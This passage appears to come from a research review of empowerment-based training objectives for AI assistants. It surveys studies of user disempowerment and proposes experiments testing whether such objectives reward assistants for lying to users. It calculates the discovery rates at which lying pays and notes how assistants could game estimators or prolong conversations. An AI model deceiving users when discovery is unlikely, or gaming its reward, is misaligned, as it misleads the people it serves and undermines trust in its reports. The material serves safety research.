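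*Who's in Charge?* describes its rates of actual disempowerment as probable lower bounds, since people often don't realise they have been misled or don't return to say so. But the rating model could also have flagged false beliefs where there were none. In validation, over 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a person's, which leaves room for error when the events are this rare. If it wrongly flagged 1 conversation in 4,000, those errors would account for about half of the apparent cases of false belief.

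The study also has no control group, so it cannot show whether the same users would have held the same beliefs without Claude, or whether any particular training method contributed. Signs of disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had submitted as feedback, but the researchers don't know why. The mix of people submitting feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

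### Scoring support for users' agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants' behaviour rather than its effects on users. It defines agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through their actions. A language model wrote 500 test messages for each of six behaviours, and another scored the replies by deducting points from ten. The table gives the average scores of 25 models as percentages.

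| Behaviour | What the user's message contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request with crucial information missing | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | An unusual personal value that conflicts with something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A paragraph with one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | A plea for the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
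| Encourage learning | A request for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the assistant become, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

No developer's models did well on everything. Anthropic's had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models weren't always better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% for maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%.

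Only the misinformation test directly concerns whether the user's factual beliefs are true. It checks whether an assistant corrects a mistake the user has already made, so an assistant could get a perfect score and still lie to the user about something else, such as a booking. Most models neither corrected the false claim nor repeated it.

Some of the other behaviours resemble what an empowerment objective might encourage. Ellis and colleagues' programming assistant, for example, stops before decisions it can't predict. But an assistant could score highly for leaving decisions to the user and still give them inaccurate information.

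The scores also depend on contested judgements about what supports agency. An experienced user may prefer a quick answer to a clarifying question, and some people want an AI companion. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, they often disagreed, and the scoring model's ratings matched their average better than individual raters' did. Each test covers a single reply to an invented user, so the benchmark can't detect a false belief that builds up over a conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to use the scores as a training target.

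## What the tests left out, and what an adequate test would contain

In most of the empowerment experiments, the assistant learned from a user's behaviour but could not tell the user anything. In the programming experiments, the assistant could write to the user but learned from fixed text. The table compares the main experiments on six features that a test for misleading behaviour would need.

| Experiment | Different views | Messages | User updates beliefs | Trained on user's live responses | More than one person | Beliefs checked against the truth |
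|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, blocks | Only the user knows the goal | No | No | No, the score assumes random moves | No | No |
| Du and colleagues, lander | Only the player sees the flags | No | Yes, people | Yes, for 50 flights each | No | No |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues, grids and foraging | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues, tag | The user can't see the assistants | No | No | Yes | Yes, pursuers | No |
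| Myers and colleagues, blocks and cooking | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Heitzig and Potham, key and door | Only the user knows the goal | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues, Disempower-Grid | Only the people know the goals | No | No | Partly, the score assumes random moves | Yes | No |
| Reddy and colleagues, cursor | Only the interface has the angle | No | Yes, people | Yes | No | No |
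| Ellis and colleagues, simulated programmers | Only the user sees the problem | Yes | Judges each suggestion | No | No | No, though the user wrote down its judgements |
| Ellis and colleagues, people | Only the user knows their plan | Yes | Yes, people | No | No | No |

No experiment combined messages with training on live responses, and none checked what users believed. Where the user and the assistant had different information, the user usually had more. An assistant can mislead someone about a fact only if it has information about that fact that the person lacks. The assistant clearly had such information only in the game of tag, where the user couldn't see its protectors, and in the cursor study, where people had to work out the angle themselves.

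Some of the researchers propose future work on parts of this gap. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* suggests tests in which the user's state is only partly observable. Yang and colleagues want to study partial observability and bystanders who adapt when an assistant keeps getting in their way. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to try to make their whole approach fail.

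### Studies that come close

No published study appears to have trained a conversational assistant on live users' responses with the users' empowerment over outcomes as the reward. Kong and colleagues come closest. They reward the assistant when simulated users give informative replies, even in what they call "honorable failures", where the assistant asks the right question but then fails at the task. However, this reward measures the user's influence over the assistant's next action, which can be large even if the user has no influence over the result.

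*Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) concerns assistants that offer emotional support. Its score rewards helpfulness and support for the user's autonomy, and penalizes the risks of dependency and coercion. The designer of such a score has to decide in advance what supporting autonomy looks like. With an empowerment objective, the calculation determines that instead, so results from a system that uses this score wouldn't show what empowerment training does.

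### What each missing feature rules out

If the user sees everything the assistant sees, the assistant cannot lie convincingly about the present state of the world or hide any of it. Emmons and colleagues treat one signal as less informative than another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing the true state. For example, a blurred photograph is less informative than a sharp one, because anyone can blur the sharp one. The assistant cannot make the user's view less informative in this way if the user always sees the true state. The user can still be wrong about what the assistant will do next, as with a feint in the cooking game.

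Without a message channel, the assistant can't make false statements, but it can still hide things and act misleadingly. Adding a channel might reduce hiding. In Emmons and colleagues' software example, an assistant that could say which versions were compatible would have no need to hide the incompatible ones. A test should therefore record false statements and hidden facts separately, because a message channel could reduce hiding while increasing false statements.

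An experimenter cannot detect a false belief in a user whose behaviour doesn't respond to evidence. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a behavioural definition of belief from earlier work by Ward and colleagues. Under this definition, an agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed that the thing was true, and would act differently if it had observed that it was false. The user in Du and colleagues' block world therefore has no beliefs about the assistant, because it heads for its goal regardless of what it observes about the assistant.

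The user also needs to be able to learn how far to trust the assistant. If they believe every message however often the assistant has lied, the assistant loses nothing by lying, and the test exaggerates the incentive to lie. Such a test also cannot detect an assistant that builds trust in order to exploit it. One reason to include long sessions is that Oberman's adviser gained from encouraging reliance only in sessions of sixteen rounds or more.

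If training doesn't use the user's live responses, the assistant can't learn that a particular false belief raises its score. This rules out most belief steering, but by-product misinformation can still occur. Ellis and colleagues' results therefore can't be evidence against belief steering, however accurate their assistant was.

The false beliefs that Heitzig and Potham predict are about what other people will do, so an experiment with only one person can't test for them. Yang and colleagues include a bystander, but that isn't enough, because the user and bystander plan routes to their own goals and don't choose strategies in response to each other. An assistant would therefore gain nothing by changing what either expected of the other. An adequate test needs a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do.

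Leaving out a measure of beliefs doesn't prevent any misleading behaviour, but it makes all of it hard to see.

### A proposed test with two doors

The following proposed design, which nobody has run, extends the two-door corridor to many rounds. In each round, a coin toss decides which door leads to room A and which to room B. Only the assistant sees the result. It must then tell the user which door leads to A, truthfully or not. The user is a simple program that believes the message and acts on it 90% of the time.

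The rooms look the same from inside. With probability *d*, a sign lights up after the user enters and shows which room it is. The user can then tell whether the message was true, so *d* is the chance that they discover a lie. Sessions end with the same probability after every round. If the last round were predictable, an assistant would have a reason to lie near the end, when losing the user's trust would matter little.

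The experimenter would vary four things:

- the training objective
- whether the user learns from being deceived
- the discovery rate *d*, set to 0, 1%, 10% or 50%
- whether there are one or two users

A learning user who discovers one lie ignores every later message in the session and guesses instead. A cleverer user would notice if the assistant lied every time and would open the opposite door. A later version of the test could therefore have the user update by Bayes' rule.

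It also matters whether the user wants a random room each round or always wants room A. The table gives the formulas' predictions for one user.

| Training objective | User wants a random room each round | User always wants room A |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | No preference | No preference |
| Effective empowerment | No preference | Lies if the user learns and can discover lies, otherwise no preference |
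| Goal-attainment power, using real chances of success | Truth | Truth |
| Goal-attainment power, using chances as the user sees them | Truth if the user learns and can discover lies, otherwise no preference | The same |

One prediction is that effective empowerment can reward the assistant for lies that the user discovers. As in the single-round corridor, a trusting user who always wants room A contributes only 0.47 bits per round, while a user who no longer trusts the assistant guesses and contributes 1 bit. If the assistant could stay silent, it would get the full bit from the first round without lying, so the experimenter should run a separate version that allows silence.

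"No preference" means that training shouldn't push the assistant either way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated random one-step environments and found that capacity, goal-attainment power and an information measure based on goals agreed on the best state only about half the time, so a result for one objective would be weak evidence about the others. They also mention that an assistant trained on goal attainment could game the choice of its own list of goals, so the experimenter should fix the list at rooms A and B.

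### The version with two users

A test with two users would replace the doors with Heitzig and Potham's game, in which each person does best by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do. The assistant can privately tell each person what the other will do, or publicly toss a coin to decide who cooperates. With probability *d*, both people see afterwards what the other did. If they discover a lie and are able to learn, they ignore the assistant from then on, and each cooperates 40% of the time.

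Here, goal-attainment power should reward lying, because telling both people to expect defection leads both to cooperate. If neither person learns, it should reward the lie at every discovery rate.

An assistant that plans ahead also needs to predict that people will stop trusting it. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 design, people's beliefs about one another are fixed inputs to the model, so the assistant wouldn't foresee any loss of trust and might lie even when lying was a bad strategy. In the 2026 design, the model of human behaviour can include how people "adapt their behavior to observed past robot behavior". The experimenter could run both designs to see whether only the second becomes honest when its lies are likely to be discovered.

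### How likely discovery must be for honesty to pay

Suppose that one lie gains the assistant *g* points and that, if the user discovers it, the assistant loses *ℓ* points in every later round compared with staying honest. If the session continues with probability γ after each round, it lasts γ/(1 − γ) more rounds on average. The expected cost of the lie is *d* × *ℓ* × γ/(1 − γ), so honesty pays when

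*d* > *g*(1 − γ) / (γ*ℓ*)

Sessions last 10 rounds on average with γ = 0.9 and 100 with γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.9, a lie puts an average of nine later rounds at risk.

In the game with two users, the simplest setting of Heitzig and Potham's long-term formula adds a penalty of 1/*p*₁² + 1/*p*₂² for each round, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two people's chances of success. The assistant tries to keep the total low. The penalty per round is 3.56 for a successful lie, 4.5 for an honest coin toss, and 8 if the users are left to themselves. One successful lie therefore lowers the total by 0.94 compared with honesty, while losing the users' trust raises it by 3.5 in each later round. With nine more rounds to come, honesty gives the lower expected total if the chance of discovery is above 0.94/(9 × 3.5), or about 3%.

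For comparison, suppose an assistant is trained on approval. One door is nearby, the other is a long walk away, and a user who always wants room A gives a thumbs-up as soon as the assistant says that A is behind the near door. An honest assistant gets a thumbs-up in half the rounds. When A is behind the far door, lying earns one extra thumbs-up. If the user discovers the lie, they never give another thumbs-up, so the assistant loses an average of half a thumbs-up per remaining round. With nine rounds left, the break-even rate of discovery is 1/(9 × 0.5), or about 22%.

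| Training objective | Gain from one lie | Loss per later round after discovery | Break-even, 10-round sessions | Break-even, 100-round sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, one user | 1 | 0.5 | 22% | 2.0% |
| Goal-attainment power, two users | 0.94 | 3.5 | 3.0% | 0.27% |
| Goal-attainment power, one user | Negative | Positive | Honesty always pays | Honesty always pays |
| Effective empowerment, one user who always wants A | 0 | −0.53 (a gain) | Honesty never pays | Honesty never pays |

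The last two rows assume that discovery is possible and that the score uses the user's real chances of success.

In longer sessions, honesty is the better strategy at much lower discovery rates, because the assistant has more to lose. But this holds only if its honest advice helps people do better than they would alone. The 3% figure assumes that the formula scores each round before the coin lands. If it scored the round afterwards, when one person has only a 33% chance of success, the coin toss would give a loss of 10, which is worse than having no assistant. The best honest alternative would be an accurate forecast, with a loss of 8, the same as without the assistant. The assistant would then lose nothing if people stopped trusting it, and no discovery rate would be high enough to make honesty the better strategy.

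The change from lying to honesty should also be gradual. Heitzig and Potham's assistant favors higher-scoring actions but doesn't always choose them, so it would sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth at rates just above or below break-even. In ten-round sessions, the proposed rates of 1% and 10% are far enough from the break-even rate of 3% to show a difference.

### Controls, and the result that would count against the worry

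One control would be an assistant that sends random messages. A user who trusted it would succeed half the time and hold a false belief in half the rounds. If a trained assistant's users were wrong more often than this, its messages would have to be systematically false rather than just uninformative.

A truth-only assistant would show how well users could do and how much the training objective rewards honesty. It works as a control in the corridor because there is only one fact to disclose. In a setting with more facts, the control would also need a rule for which ones the assistant must disclose, to prevent the selective disclosure that *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* describes.

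The approval-trained assistant should lie when discovery is impossible. If it doesn't, the training is probably too weak to find lies that win approval, and honest behaviour from the other assistants would mean little. This control should use the user's own immediate ratings. *Who's in Charge?* tested a preference model used in training Claude by generating several replies to a prompt and keeping the one the model scored highest. The model had no strong preference for replies that could disempower people, although raw user feedback suggested it would. A control that used a similar model instead of users' ratings might therefore fail to produce lies.

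The assistant trained on capacity would also serve as a control, because its score doesn't depend on what anyone believes. If it lied as often as the one trained on effective empowerment, something other than a reward for steering beliefs would probably be causing the lying.

The simulated user's beliefs are easy to measure because the user is a program that stores the probability that each door leads to A. The experimenter can compare these probabilities with the coin toss before the user moves. With human participants, the experimenter could apply the behavioural definition by checking whether they choose a different door after seeing a truthful sign.

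The worry would be weaker if the assistant trained on goal-attainment power with two users kept both users' beliefs as accurate as the truth-only assistant did, even when nobody could discover a lie. Lying gains the most in that case. The approval-trained assistant would also have to lie, to show that the training can produce lying. The game is small enough for the experimenter to calculate the best strategy exactly and confirm that an assistant gave up points by being honest.

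Each training run would take little computation, so a test could use dozens. If none of 60 runs produced a misleading assistant, the true rate would be below 5%, at 95% confidence. With five runs, the number Heitzig and Potham used in their key-and-door simulation, the same result would be consistent with a rate as high as 45%.

If an assistant trained on goal-attainment power with one user lied frequently, that would count against the theory. The calculation would have left out something about how training works, and we would have more reason to worry about the objective than the formulas imply.

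### A version with language models

A language-model version could use an office computer instead of a corridor. The user needs one of two documents, each in a folder with an uninformative name. Only the assistant can read the contents. The user asks about the folders, perhaps over several messages, and then opens one. The experimenter knows where the documents are, and can ask the user what they think is in a folder before they open it.

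*MIMESIS* (2026) offers a way to train such an assistant. It trains a model to imitate users, freezes that model, and then has the assistant hold groups of complete conversations with this simulated user. The assistant learns from how each conversation scores compared with the others in its group. An experimenter could replace the task reward with the user's empowerment. The simulated user also produces private thoughts, which *MIMESIS* turns into coaching notes for the assistant. Those thoughts could serve as a record of the user's beliefs, but the experimenter would have to keep them out of training so that the assistant doesn't learn from the measurement meant to check it.

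#### Estimating empowerment over text

Ji and colleagues note that most earlier work on empowerment used settings small enough to list every state in a table. Conversations are far too varied to list this way. The simplest solution is to ignore the wording and count only which document the user opens. This would also stop the assistant from raising its score by varying its replies.

The experimenter could then rerun each conversation from the same point and count how often each choice led to each document. Small samples make mutual information look larger than it is. By a standard approximation, 20 reruns with two choices and two outcomes overestimate it by about 0.04 bits. With ten choices and ten outcomes, the same accuracy would take about 1,600 reruns for every point scored in the conversation. A realistic task would therefore need a learned estimator, and the assistant might learn to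 exploit the estimator's errors.

An assistant could also raise its score by prolonging the conversation. Effective empowerment is a total over time, so each extra choice could add to it, even a pointless one. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) warns that assistants trained by reinforcement learning may prolong conversations by asking repetitive questions or pressing the user to stay. Fixing the number of choices in advance would prevent this. Letting the user leave would be more realistic, and the simulated user in that paper estimates after each turn how likely the conversation is to end.

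#### Finding realistic users

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained its assistants with simulated users, partly because reinforcement learning needs many conversations and each would otherwise take up a person's time. The simulated users left out part of a request, and the assistants learned to ask clarifying questions. The researchers then tested the assistants with people.

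The same order would suit a test of misleading behaviour, but the simulated users would have to trust and distrust the assistant as real people do. The break-even rate depends on how often people check what an assistant tells them and how they react to a lie. The test would overstate the benefit of lying if simulated users forgave every lie, and understate it if they never trusted the assistant again after one. An experimenter could first measure how people respond to false messages in the folder task and adjust the simulated users to match.

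#### Ethics

The experiment might succeed in training a model to deceive people. The researchers could limit the risk by using a small model, training it only on harmless facts such as the contents of folders, and keeping it private.

Tests with people raise a harder problem, because participants who know the assistant might lie will trust it less, and their trust is part of what the test measures. One compromise would be to tell volunteers beforehand that some messages are false without saying which, pay them the same amount however well they do, and explain everything afterwards. They would see messages recorded from assistants trained on simulated users, so no model would learn to deceive from their reactions. This would show whether people believe the lies, but not whether training on real people would produce different lies.
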